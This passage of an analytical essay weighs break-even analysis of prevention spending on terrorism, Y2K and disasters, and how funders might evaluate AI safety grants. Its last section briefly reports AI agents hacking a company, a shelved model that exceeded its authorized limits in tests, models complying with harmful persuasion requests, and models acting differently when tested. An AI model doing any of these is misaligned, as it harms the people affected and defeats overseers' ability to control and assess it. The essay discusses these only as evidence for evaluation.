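| Lost quality of life, $6 million per death | 14% | 6.9% | 3.5% |

They regard the first row as a lower bound on the losses because it leaves out pain and suffering. Without that row, the threshold at the standard level of risk is 7 to 13 percent.

The study leaves readers to judge whether a document check could do that much. If the rule stopped half of the attackers who would otherwise enter at a land crossing with weak documents, those attackers would have to account for 14 to 26 percent of the expected loss from terrorism for the rule to break even. That share excludes attackers who already live in the country, hold a valid passport or walk across between checkpoints. Mueller and Stewart report that the threat within the United States came mainly from small numbers of homegrown extremists, so even 14 percent looks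 high, though it is more plausible if the costliest attacks would come from foreign groups.

LaTourrette and Willis also show what happens when the analyst uses a single scenario. The model contains 740 versions of a nuclear explosion, with an average loss of $42 billion. At a slightly higher cost of $425 million a year, the document rule would pay for itself if it prevented one average explosion every 100 years. For the worst version, with a loss of $625 billion, it would need to prevent only one every 1,400 years. Almost any rule looks worthwhile by this measure, but the results are useless without an estimate of how likely the explosion is.

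The insurers' model provides another check on the $75 billion. Its standard estimate of the risk remaining with existing security in place was $2.7 to $5.2 billion a year, using the methods in the two lower rows. That is less than the $8.3 billion needed to break even. When LaTourrette and Willis doubled the level of risk, the upper figure rose to $10 billion, which is enough. The model also leaves out uninsured losses, such as damage to government buildings. So if the new security was as effective as Mueller and Stewart assumed for the sake of argument, the spending comes closer to breaking even than "four attacks a day" suggests. But if it removed only 20 percent of the original risk and left 30 percent, the remaining losses would have to be about $112 billion a year. The argument for the spending therefore depends on the new security having worked extremely well, which no outcome study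 has shown.

### What a threshold takes for granted

*The Benefit-Cost Analysis of Security Focused Regulations* (Farrow and Shapiro, 2009) criticizes DHS for leaving key assumptions of its break-even analyses implicit. Security rules had largely gone without the benefit-cost analysis that is routine for transport and environmental rules, partly on the grounds that the probabilities were too poorly understood. Farrow and Shapiro want agencies to move toward estimating benefits explicitly, though they expect this to be difficult.

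The border study's openly stated assumptions can still bias its break-even threshold. Its cost figure may omit trade lost to slower crossings, which would make the threshold too low. The study counts reduced terrorism as the only benefit, so the threshold is too high if document checks also catch smugglers.

A less visible assumption is that no other rule reduces the same risk. Suppose ten rules each need to remove 13 percent of the original expected loss to break even. Each target looks achievable, but together the rules would have to remove 130 percent of the loss. Even if each rule removed 13 percent of the loss remaining after the earlier ones, the tenth would start with only 29 percent of the original loss and would have to remove 46 percent of that to break even. An agency that analyzes each rule separately against the original baseline can approve all ten even though they cannot all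 break even.

Passing the break-even test means only that a program is better than nothing. Another use of the money might save more lives. Mueller and Stewart cite a group of experts, assembled by the Danish writer Bjørn Lomborg, who calculated that spending $2 billion on immunization and nutrition could save 1.5 million lives. Few of those lives would be American, and a security budget can't easily be moved to child health abroad, but smoke alarms or safer roads at home might also save more lives for the same money.

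### Objections and replies

In break-even analysis, N includes attacks that the program deterred people from attempting, so critics are wrong when they say, as they often do, that the formula ignores deterrence. But it is hard to judge whether N is plausible. An evaluator who looks at the number of attacks under existing security, or even at the number of foiled plots, will underestimate it. Mueller and Stewart reply that deterrence would have to be enormous to justify the spending. An American's chance of dying in a terrorist attack was about 1 in 3.5 million a year. For the risk to reach 1 in 100,000, a common limit for acceptable risk, deaths would have to rise thirty-five-fold, to more than 3,000 a year. They add that Britain, Canada and Australia spend proportionally less than half as much as the United States, although Britain seems to face a greater internal threat. This comparison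 is suggestive, but the three countries may also benefit from American intelligence.

R is lower when attackers adapt. If a checkpoint stops 40 percent of attacks but half of the attackers it stops do equal harm elsewhere, R is 20 percent and the threshold doubles. Analysts who consider a single scenario will miss this displacement. A model that covers many targets can represent it if the experts behind it guess correctly where the attackers would go.

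How much to spend on preventing extreme losses depends on values as well as probabilities. The formula treats a 1 in 1,000 chance of losing $1 trillion the same as a certain loss of $1 billion. LaTourrette and Willis accept that this can mislead, and that a government might reasonably pay more than the expected saving to avoid a catastrophe from which a country could not recover. Mueller and Stewart answer that officials already concentrate on the worst case and neglect how unlikely it is. Each side is right about some decisions. Paying extra is reasonable for a program that demonstrably reduces irreversible harm, but not for one aimed at car bombs, because a country can recover from those attacks.

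Fear and liberty are harder to include in the calculation. People may dread a terrorist attack more than a car crash that kills as many, and an analysis can reflect this by placing a higher value on each life. In the border study, doubling that value from $3 million to $6 million lowers the threshold from 13 to 8.8 percent, so even strong dread changes the result less than the choice of scenario does. Security measures can also cause harm by changing how people behave. Mueller and Stewart cite an estimate that airport delays cause 500 extra road deaths a year because some travelers drive instead of fly. That is more than the 200 to 300 people whom Muslim extremists killed annually outside war zones worldwide.

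Evaluators can also use break-even analysis for unmeasured costs, such as lost liberty. Circular A-4 includes calculating how large such a cost would have to be to cancel the benefits. Suppose a document rule costs $360 million a year and prevents $500 million of losses. The rule is worth having unless the lost privacy and convenience are worth more than $140 million, or $2.80 for each of 50 million travelers. People can discuss whether the loss to a traveler is greater than $2.80 even though nobody can measure what privacy is worth to that traveler.

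The most serious objection is that someone still has to judge whether the threshold is plausible. Two officials can agree that a rule must remove 7 percent of terrorism risk and disagree about whether it will. LaTourrette and Willis concede that the method shows only what a rule must achieve. The workshop recommended gathering evidence while introducing a rule, for example through pilot programs or a phased start. Customs and Border Protection had done something similar with a rule requiring importers to send cargo details in advance. When its analysis showed how uncertain the effects were, it issued an interim version to learn more before making the rule final.

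### The procedure, with the shoe rule

The shoe rule is small enough to show the whole procedure. All the starting values here are invented.

1. **State the threshold.** Suppose 600 million passengers a year each lose 30 seconds, or 5 million hours in all. At $40 an hour, the cost is $200 million a year. A successful shoe bombing costs $2 billion, and taking off shoes prevents half of them. The rule pays if there would otherwise be one successful shoe bombing every five years (200 ÷ (2,000 × 0.5) = 0.2).

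2. **Vary the inputs**, one at a time at first, to find out which ones matter.

| Change | Threshold |
|---|---|
| None | One bombing every 5 years |
| Passengers' time is worth $20 an hour | One every 10 years |
| Half of the thwarted bombers do equal harm elsewhere | Two every 5 years |
| The bombing frightens people away from flying, and the loss is $20 billion | One every 50 years |
| Other layers of security would catch most shoe bombs anyway, so the rule prevents only 5 percent | Two a year |

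3. **Compare the threshold with independent evidence.** If there would have been a bombing every five years and the rule prevented half, the chance of nineteen quiet years was 15 percent. If there would have been one every fifty years, it was 83 percent. The record therefore counts moderately against the first threshold and hardly at all against the second. Insurance prices can also help. In 2009 the median premium for terrorism coverage on a $303 million property was $9,541 a year, from which Mueller and Stewart infer that insurers put the risk below 1 in 30,000. But the government had agreed to share insurers' losses from large attacks, so the premium may be too low a guide.

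4. **Say what would change the decision.** The table points to two studies. Economists could estimate how much people cut back on flying after earlier airliner bombings, which would narrow the gap between $2 billion and $20 billion. Undercover testers could carry fake explosives through the scanners in the shoes on their feet and then, at other checkpoints, in shoes they had taken off. If the scanners did equally well both times, the rule would add almost nothing, and an official could drop it without knowing how many shoe bombers there are. If they missed most of the shoes that testers kept on, the official would have to go back to the second row from the bottom and decide whether one bombing in fifty years is likely.

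## How incentives distort spending on prevention and its evaluation

A break-even calculation shows what a program has to achieve, but officials also consider the consequences for themselves. They may get no credit for a levee that keeps the river out of town, which encourages them to spend too little on prevention. They may also spend too much, because refusing to pay for a precaution could lead to them losing their jobs if the disaster comes. Lack of credit seems to be the main problem in disaster preparedness, while fear of blame drove much of the spending to prevent Y2K failures and terrorism.

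### Votes for relief, none for preparedness

In *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, Healy and Malhotra (2009) compared returns from the five presidential elections from 1988 to 2004 with federal disaster spending in the three years before each one, in nearly all of the 3,141 US counties. Relief spending included grants to families and payments to farmers for lost crops. Preparedness spending included flood control, firefighter training and earthquake planning. From 1985 to 2004, the government spent an average of $3.05 billion a year on relief and $195 million on preparedness, a ratio of about 16 to 1.

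Their model compares each county with itself over time and removes national swings. In simplified form it is

vote share of the president's party = county's usual level + national swing + 0.454 × relief − 0.136 × preparedness + other terms

Relief and preparedness are each ln(dollars per person + 1). The other terms include disaster damage and the party's previous result in the county.

If relief rises from $1 to $10 per person, the president's party gains 0.454 × (ln 11 − ln 2), or about 0.77 percentage points, at roughly $27,000 per extra vote. The estimate for preparedness is slightly negative and statistically indistinguishable from zero. For the same increase in preparedness spending, the 95 percent interval is fairly narrow, from a loss of about 0.6 points to a gain of about 0.1, so any reward for preparedness is much smaller than the reward for relief.

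Healy and Malhotra tested several explanations. Voters might credit a finished project to an earlier president, but projects that began and ended within one presidential term won no votes either. Unusually large projects also won no votes. The best clue comes from relief spending, which won votes only when it went to individuals. Relief for shared needs, such as clearing debris, had no measurable effect. Only 0.4 percent of preparedness money went to individuals, so the data can't show whether voters ignore prevention or ignore any benefit that isn't paid to individuals. If it is the latter, prevention spending might win votes when it goes to individuals, for example as grants to homeowners for stronger roofs.

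Presidents seem to have directed more disaster relief to counties that supported their party. A county received about 1.8 percent more relief for each additional percentage point of its vote that went to the president's party at the last election. Preparedness money showed no such pattern.

### How $1 becomes $15

The same research produced the estimate that $1 of preparedness avoids about $15 of damage.

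1. A 1 percent increase in a county's preparedness spending over two election cycles went with 0.105 percent less damage in the next cycle. The model accounts for earlier damage, because a county that has just had a terrible flood will probably have a quieter few years whatever it spends.
2. Damage averaged $47 billion over the three years before each election, which is the period the model counts as a cycle, so 0.105 percent of it is about $49.4 million.
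3. Preparedness spending over the two earlier cycles averaged $670 million, so a 1 percent increase costs $6.7 million. Dividing $49.4 million by $6.7 million gives $7.37 of avoided damage per dollar in one cycle.
4. The protection continues after that, but it wears out by an assumed 6 percent a year, and future savings lose value at 4 percent interest. Elections are four years apart, so each cycle counts for about two-thirds as much as the one before. Adding up all future cycles gives about $15.

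The statistical margin of error in step 1 alone puts the result anywhere from about $3 to $27. The conversion in step 2 may also make the result too high, because the model adds $1 before taking the logarithm, so a 1 percent increase in spending changes the measure by less than 1 percent in counties that spend only a dollar or two per person. The $15 figure is an average, so the next project would probably return less, as Healy and Malhotra acknowledge. Even $3 would be a good return, so the argument that the government spends too little would hold even if the estimate were far too high, though perhaps not if all these problems were combined.

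### Surveys that point the other way

When asked directly, most people favor disaster prevention over relief. In a 2021 survey of 2,932 Americans reported in *The Politics of Disaster Prevention* (Gilens, Mendelberg and Short, 2024), 69 percent wanted the government to put prevention ahead of relief, and 20 percent wanted the opposite. Respondents also rated an imaginary governor who had raised taxes and cut other programs to pay for one or the other. Spending more on prevention improved the governor's rating 3.3 times as much as spending more on relief.

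Survey respondents may say they support prevention because it sounds responsible. To check for this, Gilens and colleagues asked respondents to write down their thoughts on disaster spending before the survey mentioned prevention. Thirty percent mentioned prevention and 33 percent mentioned relief. Respondents still favored prevention over relief by a wide margin after reading arguments for both.

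In *Ready When the Big One Comes*, Bechtel and Mannino (2021) asked 2,618 Americans to divide $100 million between disaster preparedness and relief. The median respondent gave 48 percent to preparedness, far more than its actual share of federal spending. A second question described a dam that would reduce the damage from a flood by $20 million, on a river that floods once every ten years. The researchers randomly set the dam's price at $2 million, $8 million or $14 million. Support fell as the price rose, and in a separate experiment it rose when people learned how effective preparedness is. Having lived through a disaster had no consistent effect on support.

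Politicians may misjudge how much voters care about preparedness. According to the 2035 Initiative's *Voters care about disaster preparedness just as much as relief*, a brief on research by Anderson, DeLeo and Taylor, state legislators typically think the public cares more about relief. In the survey behind that research, people wanted their state to spend about six times as much on both preparedness and relief.

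These results are consistent with the election returns, because survey respondents learn what the candidate did from the survey itself. A real voter has to find out, remember it in the voting booth, and care about it more than about taxes or the candidate's party. People find out about hurricane relief when they receive a check. But suppose that a new levee would win over 2 percent of a county's voters if they all knew who had paid for it, and only one in 20 knows. The president's party would gain 0.1 points, which is too little for Healy and Malhotra to detect.

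Ballot measures are a better test of whether people mean what they say, because voters learn about the project from the question. Gilens and colleagues found 11 state referendums on disaster preparedness that legislatures had put on general election ballots since 1990. Voters approved nine of them (82 percent), compared with 75 percent of all such referendums. Eleven votes are too few to show that prevention is especially popular, because even at the ordinary 75 percent rate, nine or more would pass about 46 percent of the time. But the results are hard to reconcile with the idea that voters don't want prevention. Officials probably have to publicize prevention to get credit for it, and they are unlikely to try if they believe voters don't care.

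### Firefighting inside companies

Companies neglect maintenance even though machines break down often and managers could measure the benefit of simple improvements within months. The rarity of floods may therefore not be the only reason voters neglect prevention. In *Nobody Ever Gets Credit for Fixing Problems that Never Happened*, Repenning and Sterman (2001) draw on more than a dozen case studies in industries such as cars, semiconductors and oil to describe a loop they call the capability trap.

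1. Output falls short of the target, and managers press people to work harder.
2. When workers run out of spare hours, they skip maintenance, training or record-keeping.
3. Output rises at once, because machines take time to wear.
4. Breakdowns later become more frequent, output falls again, and managers press harder.

Suppose a crew works 40 hours a week, 32 on production and eight on maintenance, and makes ten parts per production hour, or 320 a week. If it shifts the maintenance hours to production, it makes 400. But if productivity then falls by 5 percent a month, the crew makes only about 310 parts a week after five months, with no time left for the maintenance that would help.

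Managers often misread the early rise in output. In an example from Repenning and Sterman, pressure leads each person to work six extra hours, two from shorter breaks and four from skipped improvement work. The manager can't tell the two sources apart and concludes that people had been slacking for all six hours. When output drops months later, the manager's obvious explanation is that they are slacking again.

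In the article's interviews, a manager at an electronics plant said that supervisors spent all their time keeping the line going and never got to preventive maintenance. Engineers at another company called their weekly progress meeting the "liars' club" because everyone hid defects, hoping someone else would have to admit to one first. A project leader elsewhere said he was promoted for rescuing troubled projects. If companies promote people like him, more and more of their senior managers will be people who are good at emergencies, and such managers tend to favor others like themselves.

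The case studies are good evidence that the loop exists but weaker evidence of how common it is. Repenning and Sterman developed the theory from two projects at one carmaker, then saw the same loop in almost every organization they studied. They did not count how many promotions went to people who fixed crises. Their account still suggests that measuring the benefits of prevention isn't enough, and that somebody also has to protect the time it takes.

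### When blame leads to overspending

Quiggin describes the opposite pressure in the years before 2000. A manager who proposed to fix computers only when they failed could expect little thanks for the savings, and blame for any serious failure.

| Manager's choice | Something fails | Nothing fails |
|---|---|---|
| Check and repair everything | "We did all we could" | Credit for a successful program |
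| Fix on failure | Blame, perhaps a lawsuit | Modest savings that few people notice |

This can make overspending sensible for the manager even when it is bad for the company. Suppose that full repairs cost $900,000, while waiting to repair things until they fail carries a 1 percent chance of a $20 million loss. The company would save $700,000 on average by waiting. But if the manager would get a $5,000 bonus for the savings and lose $1 million in future earnings after a disaster, waiting costs the manager about $5,000 on average, so the manager orders the repairs.

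Quiggin thinks that the fear of lawsuits made this worse, especially in the United States, where juries had little sympathy for companies that ignored a known risk. He thinks lobbying by consultants only amplified an existing worry. English-speaking countries, which have similar liability laws, made the greatest effort, and nobody sued over wasted repairs afterwards. Both facts fit his account. But he also notes that alarming news traveled faster between countries with a common language, so the greater effort in those countries doesn't show how much liability mattered.

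Mueller and Stewart see political pressure behind American counterterrorism spending as well. They accept that the public demands that officials do something, but point out that nobody demanded any particular measure, such as making passengers take off their shoes. They think the pressure explains wasteful spending but doesn't excuse it.

### Which pressure wins

Four conditions seem to matter most.

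| Condition | Too little spending is likelier when | Too much spending is likelier when |
|---|---|---|
| Salience | The last disaster was long ago | A recent or much-discussed threat frightens people |
| Date | Nobody knows when the harm will come, so one more year's delay looks harmless | Everyone knows the date and can see who was unprepared |
| Liability | People treat the harm as bad luck | Courts or voters punish whoever ignored a warning |
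| Who pays | The official's own budget pays and others benefit | Others bear the cost, such as passengers in a queue |

The federal budget allows a rough comparison of spending on more and less salient risks. Between the 2000 and 2004 election cycles, preparedness spending, which includes protection against floods, fell from $1.59 to $0.53 per person, excluding a grant program for fire departments. Those grants, mostly related to terrorism, grew so much after September 11 that the total including them rose from $1.75 to $3.55 per person.

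Public concern fades after a disaster, though. In late 2006, a year after Hurricane Katrina, 30 percent of New Orleans residents put repairing the levees and pumps among their top two priorities for rebuilding. By mid-2008, only 2 percent named hurricane protection as their main concern. The survey question had changed and engineers had repaired many of the levees by then, but the drop is still large. After Hurricane Betsy in 1965, the government began strengthening the city's defenses and planned to finish by 1978. The completion date slipped to 1991 and then to 2008, so the work was unfinished when Katrina hit in 2005.

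Federal disaster aid can weaken a town's incentive to pay for prevention. In an invented example, a levee would cost a town $10 million and prevent $30 million of expected damage. If the federal government would cover 75 percent of any flood damage, the levee would save the town only $7.5 million. The town would then expect to lose $2.5 million by building it, even though the country as a whole would gain $20 million.

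Nobody has tested the four conditions separately, and they often occur together. Y2K had a fixed date, constant publicity and a threat of lawsuits, so its example doesn't show which of them raised spending most.

### Why neither side wants an evaluation

People who run a well-funded program have little to gain from an evaluation, because bad results could end their funding and good results wouldn't increase it. Even managers who are right to believe in their program have reason to worry. As the city example showed, when a program halves the rate of a rare disaster, an evaluation will usually not find a statistically significant effect.

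Critics of a prevention program also have reasons to avoid evaluating it. A politician who cuts a program doesn't want an official estimate of the damage it would have prevented. If officials already treat the program as unproven, a study can only weaken the case for cutting it.

The Y2K programs had almost no organized critics, and Quiggin thinks this is why so little evaluation followed. When everyone in authority has backed a policy, nobody is eager to find out that it cost too much. An evaluation would mainly have helped whoever faced the next scare of this kind, and those people had no say in whether one was done. Skeptics had faced the same problem earlier, since everybody would share the savings if they were right, but they alone would take the blame if they were wrong.

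### The canceled FEMA grants

In April 2025 FEMA announced it was ending Building Resilient Infrastructure and Communities (BRIC), its main grant program for protecting communities before disasters. It canceled all applications from fiscal years 2020 to 2023. The agency called BRIC wasteful and ineffective and said the program had focused more on political agendas than on helping disaster victims. FEMA said it had paid out only $133 million through BRIC, and that more than $3.6 billion would stay in the Disaster Relief Fund for response and recovery.

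The cancellation therefore kept money for the kind of spending that voters had rewarded in Healy and Malhotra's data. That fits their theory, though it doesn't prove that anyone at FEMA was thinking about votes. The low payout justified criticism of the program's slowness, but it also meant that few projects were finished and could be tested by a storm. FEMA's announcement gave no estimate of the damage the canceled projects would have prevented. Defenders mostly cited the 6-to-1 ratio for federal mitigation grants in general, which is a simulated average for other projects.

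A group of states sued in July 2025. In August a federal judge in Massachusetts temporarily barred FEMA from spending the money on anything else, and in December he ruled that the cancellation was unlawful and ordered the agency to reverse it. He had to decide whether the executive branch could end a program that Congress had created and funded, not whether the grants reduce damage, so the ruling provides no evidence that they do.

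### Remedies that people have tried

BRIC was meant to correct weak incentives for prevention. A 2018 law let FEMA set aside for prevention an amount equal to 6 percent of its estimated disaster grants, so the money would grow with the cost of disasters instead of depending on a separate vote each year. BRIC's cancellation shows the weakness of this design, since FEMA still controlled whether the money went out.

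**Making prevention visible.** In the late 1990s, a FEMA program called Project Impact gave 57 communities grants of $500,000 or $1 million and involved local businesses and community leaders. Between 1996 and 2000, the change in the Democratic share of the presidential vote was 1.9 points more favorable to Democrats in the participating counties than elsewhere. Healy and Malhotra treat this as only suggestive, because the chosen communities may have differed in other ways. The program was popular with participants, but the Bush administration canceled it in February 2001, the same day an earthquake struck the Seattle area, where supporters credited Project Impact with limiting the damage.

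In the successful companies that Repenning and Sterman studied, leaders often used the time saved by early improvements to make further improvements. Other companies cut staff or raised targets as soon as the first gains appeared, and progress stalled. The successful companies were exceptions, and their leaders may also have been better in other ways.

Quiggin suggests appointing someone to argue against the consensus, as the Catholic Church did with its "Devil's Advocate", who collected evidence against candidates for sainthood. Pope John Paul II abolished the office in 1983 and then created more saints than all his predecessors since the 16th century combined. Quiggin takes this as a sign that the office had been a real obstacle. But a pope who wanted more saints would both abolish the office and approve more candidates, so we can't attribute the whole increase to the abolition. Quiggin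 doubts that a skeptic would have prevented the overspending on Y2K, though one might have reduced it.

**Independent evaluators.** The criminologists Anthony Petrosino and Haluk Soydan pooled experiments on programs for offenders and found larger effects when the evaluators had also helped to develop the program. Evaluators may judge their own work leniently, or programs may run better when their developers are involved. Either way, a government that wants to know how a program will perform without its developers should commission an outside evaluation. Getting a government to act on the findings is harder. The TSA, for example, kept its standalone behavior detection program for four years after GAO criticized it.

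**Money set aside for evaluation.** The US government's home-visiting program sends nurses and other visitors to families with young children, partly to prevent child abuse and neglect. The 2010 law that created it reserved 3 percent of its funds for research, evaluation and technical help. That money paid for a randomized trial with more than 4,000 families, run by an outside research organization, which found mostly small benefits. Congress still extended the program in 2022 and increased its funding, so small benefits don't always end a program's funding. By contrast, a 2018 law on evidence in government requires large agencies to appoint evaluation officers and publish evaluation plans, but doesn't reserve any money for the studies, so an agency can comply and still postpone the studies that pose the most risk to it. A set-aside works better because Congress commits the money before anyone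 knows whether the results will be welcome.

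## What funders of AI risk reduction can use

Foundations, wealthy donors and governments pay for work meant to prevent harm from AI, including research on keeping AI models under control, tests for dangerous abilities, policy advocacy, and training for new researchers. A foundation doesn't face elections, so it could publish an unflattering evaluation of its own grants more easily than the officials in the last section could, but it still has to find something to measure.

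### What the funders publish

Coefficient Giving, known until November 2025 as Open Philanthropy, spends far more than the other funders described here. Its *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) reports that it committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding (training people and starting organizations) in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and is on track for over $1 billion in 2026. These figures count only the money going in, so they measure even less than outputs do. The head of this grantmaking calls them "a proxy" for finding more opportunities worth funding, and says the real aim is progress on the problem. The update does not estimate how much the grants have reduced any risk.

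Coefficient also says it is making decisions faster because it thinks AI that transforms society may arrive within a few years. It approved one $10 million grant 12 days after the first conversation. Moving this fast may be right if so little time is left, but a funder that wants baseline data has to collect it before the grantee starts work.

Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) gives different kinds of evidence for different causes. Alexander Berger, the chief executive, credits the global health grants with saving over 100,000 lives. He writes that Coefficient "jumpstarted" the field of AI safety and security, beginning in 2015. His most concrete example is MATS, which trains AI safety researchers and reports that over 80 percent of its alumni now work full-time in the field.

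Some of those people would have found such jobs without MATS. The program admits only 4 to 7 percent of applicants, in cohorts of about 100, so each cohort leaves well over 1,000 rejected applicants for comparison. If, for example, 80 percent of those who barely got in now work in AI safety, compared with 60 percent of those who barely missed, the program raised that share by about 20 percentage points for people near the cutoff. Funders would need a further study to find out whether their work makes AI safer.

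The Long-Term Future Fund has made more than 820 grants since 2017, totaling just under $35 million, and is now closing. In *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund*, its outgoing lead attributes the fund's track record mostly to particular people's judgment. That is a candid reason not to pass the name to a new team, but it gives the new team no method to copy.

Its successor, the Transformative AI Fund, plans quarterly reports that include an assessment of impact. EA Funds, which runs the fund, promised the first before the end of 2026. The fund expects most grants to achieve little and a few great successes to make up for the rest, which will make the early reports hard to interpret. If each good grant has a 1 in 50 chance of being a great success, a fund that makes 50 of them has a 36 percent chance of having none, and its first reports could then look the same as those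 of a fund that chooses badly.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund has a panel of evaluators rank projects, and each donor decides how much weight to give each evaluator. According to the *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement*, twelve people served as evaluators for the donor Jaan Tallinn in 2025, and nine agreed to be named publicly. The fund expects to distribute $20 million to $40 million in 2026. Each ranking is a forecast of which projects will do well, so if outsiders later judged the projects without knowing who had favored them, donors could give more weight to the evaluators who had forecast best.

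The British government has several programs. The AI Security Institute chose 20 projects from over 300 applications and gave each up to £200,000 to protect the systems and infrastructure that use AI. The institute says on its website that its approach ensures that grants generate "high impact outcomes", though nobody can know that when a project starts. Capacity's *OpenAI, Microsoft boost UK Alignment Project* (2026) reports that a larger program, the Alignment Project, has over £27 million for 60 projects in eight countries, including about £5.6 million from OpenAI. The institute wants the program to find ways to stop AI systems from carrying out dangerous actions they attempt, and to design systems that don't attempt them. Researchers can test both on existing models.

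### Which AI harms leave evidence

Some AI failures are more common than house fires, which makes it easier to measure whether prevention works. Founders Pledge, which funds work on AI, reports that the most advanced models will often agree to persuade a user toward harmful ends, such as glorifying terrorism. A tester can make such a request 10,000 times, count how often the model complies, and repeat the test after a fix.

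Serious incidents are rarer. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out tasks by themselves) hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Investigators can reconstruct such an event in detail and find out which safeguards failed, but a handful of incidents is too few to show whether a particular grant made them less frequent.

No AI catastrophe has ever happened, so funders have no feedback from one. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) explains why evidence about smaller failures helps only in part. To cause a catastrophe, a failure would have to do real damage, spread widely and defeat people's attempts to stop it. To cause extinction, it would also have to leave no survivors. Evidence for one step is not evidence for the rest, and known faults in today's models don't establish any particular probability of extinction.

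When there are several routes to catastrophe, halving the risk from one of them reduces the total risk by less than half. Suppose there are three routes, with yearly risks of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3 percent. A grant that halves the first risk lowers the total from 1 percent to 0.8 percent, a reduction of a fifth. The reduction is smaller if someone blocked on the first route would take another.

### Outcome studies of AI models

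In August 2026, Anthropic published a study of automated researchers (AI systems that carry out research tasks) that measured reductions in ten kinds of model failure. Outcome studies are much easier for AI models than for counterterrorism, where nobody can observe what would have happened at an airport without a security measure. Researchers can copy a model, change one copy and give both the same tests. The unchanged copy shows what would have happened without the change.

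Such a study gives good evidence of whether the change reduced these failures in this model on these tests. A funder would also want to know whether the improvement lasts when the company trains its next model and whether it extends to failures that nobody thought to test. Anthropic was measuring failures in the kind of product it sells, so an outside team should repeat the work.

Automated research worsens an old statistical problem because it can try hundreds of repairs, and the more it tries, the more likely it is that a useless one will look effective by luck. If researchers try 20 useless repairs, and each has a 5 percent chance of looking effective, there is a 64 percent chance that at least one will. The remedy is to keep some tests hidden until the end and use them once, on the repair that did best.

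Even very good test results are weak evidence about rare failures. Suppose a model passes 10,000 tests without one dangerous action. By the rule of three, the true rate could still be as high as 3 in 10,000. If customers give the model a million similar tasks a day, that rate would produce 300 dangerous actions daily. To bring the upper limit down to one in a million, testers would need three million clean tests that resemble real use.

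More tests don't help if the model behaves differently when tested. A model might pick up signs that a situation is artificial, much as airport screeners may have recognized local testers. Tests on today's models also can't show how a more capable future model will behave, especially if the danger comes from abilities today's models lack.

### Auditing the decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra

Funders will also hear claims about disasters averted. A possible example is OpenAI's decision not to release a model called GPT-6.1 Astra. According to Reuters (2026), in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, the company dropped a public release planned for October after the model did not reliably stay within its authorized limits in internal tests.

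The five questions for foiled plots apply with small changes.

| Question | GPT-6.1 Astra |
|---|---|
| Was there a danger? | Yes, since the model exceeded its authority in tests |
| Could it have done serious harm? | Plausibly, since other OpenAI agents had hacked a company in July |
| What did the safety program contribute? | OpenAI's own tests found the fault. Any contribution from outside grants is unknown |
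| Would other means have found it in time? | Perhaps outside testers, or customers after some harm |
| Would the harm have failed to happen anyway? | Unknown. Customers' own safeguards might have contained it |

This is reasonable evidence that testing can change a company's decision, but weak evidence that any particular grant made a difference. That is because OpenAI had strong reasons of its own to be careful after the Hugging Face attack, and a company may also have commercial reasons for a delay.

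To claim some credit, a funder would have to show that a grantee designed the test, trained the people who ran it, or made the company more willing to act on the result. Suppose the release had a 20 percent chance of causing a serious incident, and the funder's grants raised the chance that OpenAI would hold it back from 70 to 80 percent. The grants then prevented 0.02 incidents on average.

Shelving a release also leaves some of the danger in place. The company still has the model and may use it internally or release a successor with the same fault. Customers who wanted the model may choose a competitor's product, which could be safer or more dangerous. An auditor should therefore return a year later to check what OpenAI repaired and what its customers used instead.

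### Comparing companies

If some AI companies let outside evaluators in earlier than others, researchers could compare the companies during the gap. Suppose Company A brings in evaluators in January and Company B waits until the next year. That year, A's models go from 20 unauthorized actions per 100,000 tasks to 10, while B's go from 20 to 16. B's improvement suggests that A would have reached 16 without the evaluators, and so that they prevented six unauthorized actions per 100,000 tasks.

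Spillovers could make that estimate too low, as shared patches did for Y2K. B may have read the evaluators' published findings about A, or hired someone who had worked with them. If B would otherwise have stayed at 20, the evaluators prevented ten unauthorized actions per 100,000 tasks at A and four at B.

The evaluators may also make their own results look bad, because people who look harder find more failures. A's incident reports could rise even as its models get safer. Researchers should give both companies' models the same outside tests instead of comparing the companies' own reports. That isn't easy yet because regulators, according to Founders Pledge, lack the means to test for the right risks and compare the results.

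There are also few companies to compare. If six companies took part and a lottery chose three to start early, there would be 20 ways to choose the three. Even if all three early companies ended up safer than the other three, there would be a 1 in 20 chance of that happening by luck. Without a lottery, the result would be weaker evidence, because the companies that volunteer first are probably the most careful.

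Comparing states that adopt audit laws at different times is a poor way to measure the laws' effect, because companies generally sell the same model everywhere. If a law in one state leads a company to repair its model, customers in other states get the repair too, so the comparison would show no effect even if the law worked perfectly. Researchers could instead compare companies just above and just below the law's size threshold, though at the top of the industry there may be only a few on either side.

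There are more grants to study than companies. Britain's program had over 300 applicants for 20 awards. The lottery suggested earlier for grants against violent extremism would work here too, at least among proposals reviewers rated about equal. Some applicants who lost the draw would find money elsewhere, which would also be useful to know.

### A threshold that almost anything can pass

Coefficient expects to commit about $1 billion to AI in 2026. A program that costs that much each year breaks even if it lowers the yearly chance of a $100 trillion catastrophe by 1 in 100,000 ($1 billion ÷ $100 trillion). That loss is roughly one year of the world's economic output and doesn't count deaths. If everyone died, and we valued each of eight billion lives at $3 million, the threshold would fall to about 1 in 24 million.

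The reduction is in absolute terms, so how demanding it is depends on the unknown base rate.

| Yearly risk without the program | Share of the risk that the program must remove |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.1% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 10% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 100% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | Impossible |

Someone who puts the risk at 1 percent a year will approve almost any program with a sensible plan, while someone who puts it at one in a million will reject them all, at least if preventing catastrophe is the only benefit. The calculation shows that they disagree about the size of the risk, but no record can settle that disagreement, because by the rule of three it would take 300,000 years without a catastrophe to bring the upper limit on the risk down to 1 in 100,000 a year.

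The threshold also can't rank programs. If preventing a catastrophe is worth $100 trillion, a $10 million grant pays for itself with a one-time reduction in risk of 1 in 10 million. If one such grant lowers the risk by 1 in 5 million and another by 1 in 50,000, both pass, but the second is a hundred times better. A funder with a limited budget needs to know which is which. Coefficient Giving has traditionally tried to equalize returns by moving money wherever an additional dollar does the most good. That requires estimates of each program's effect, which a break-even test doesn't provide.

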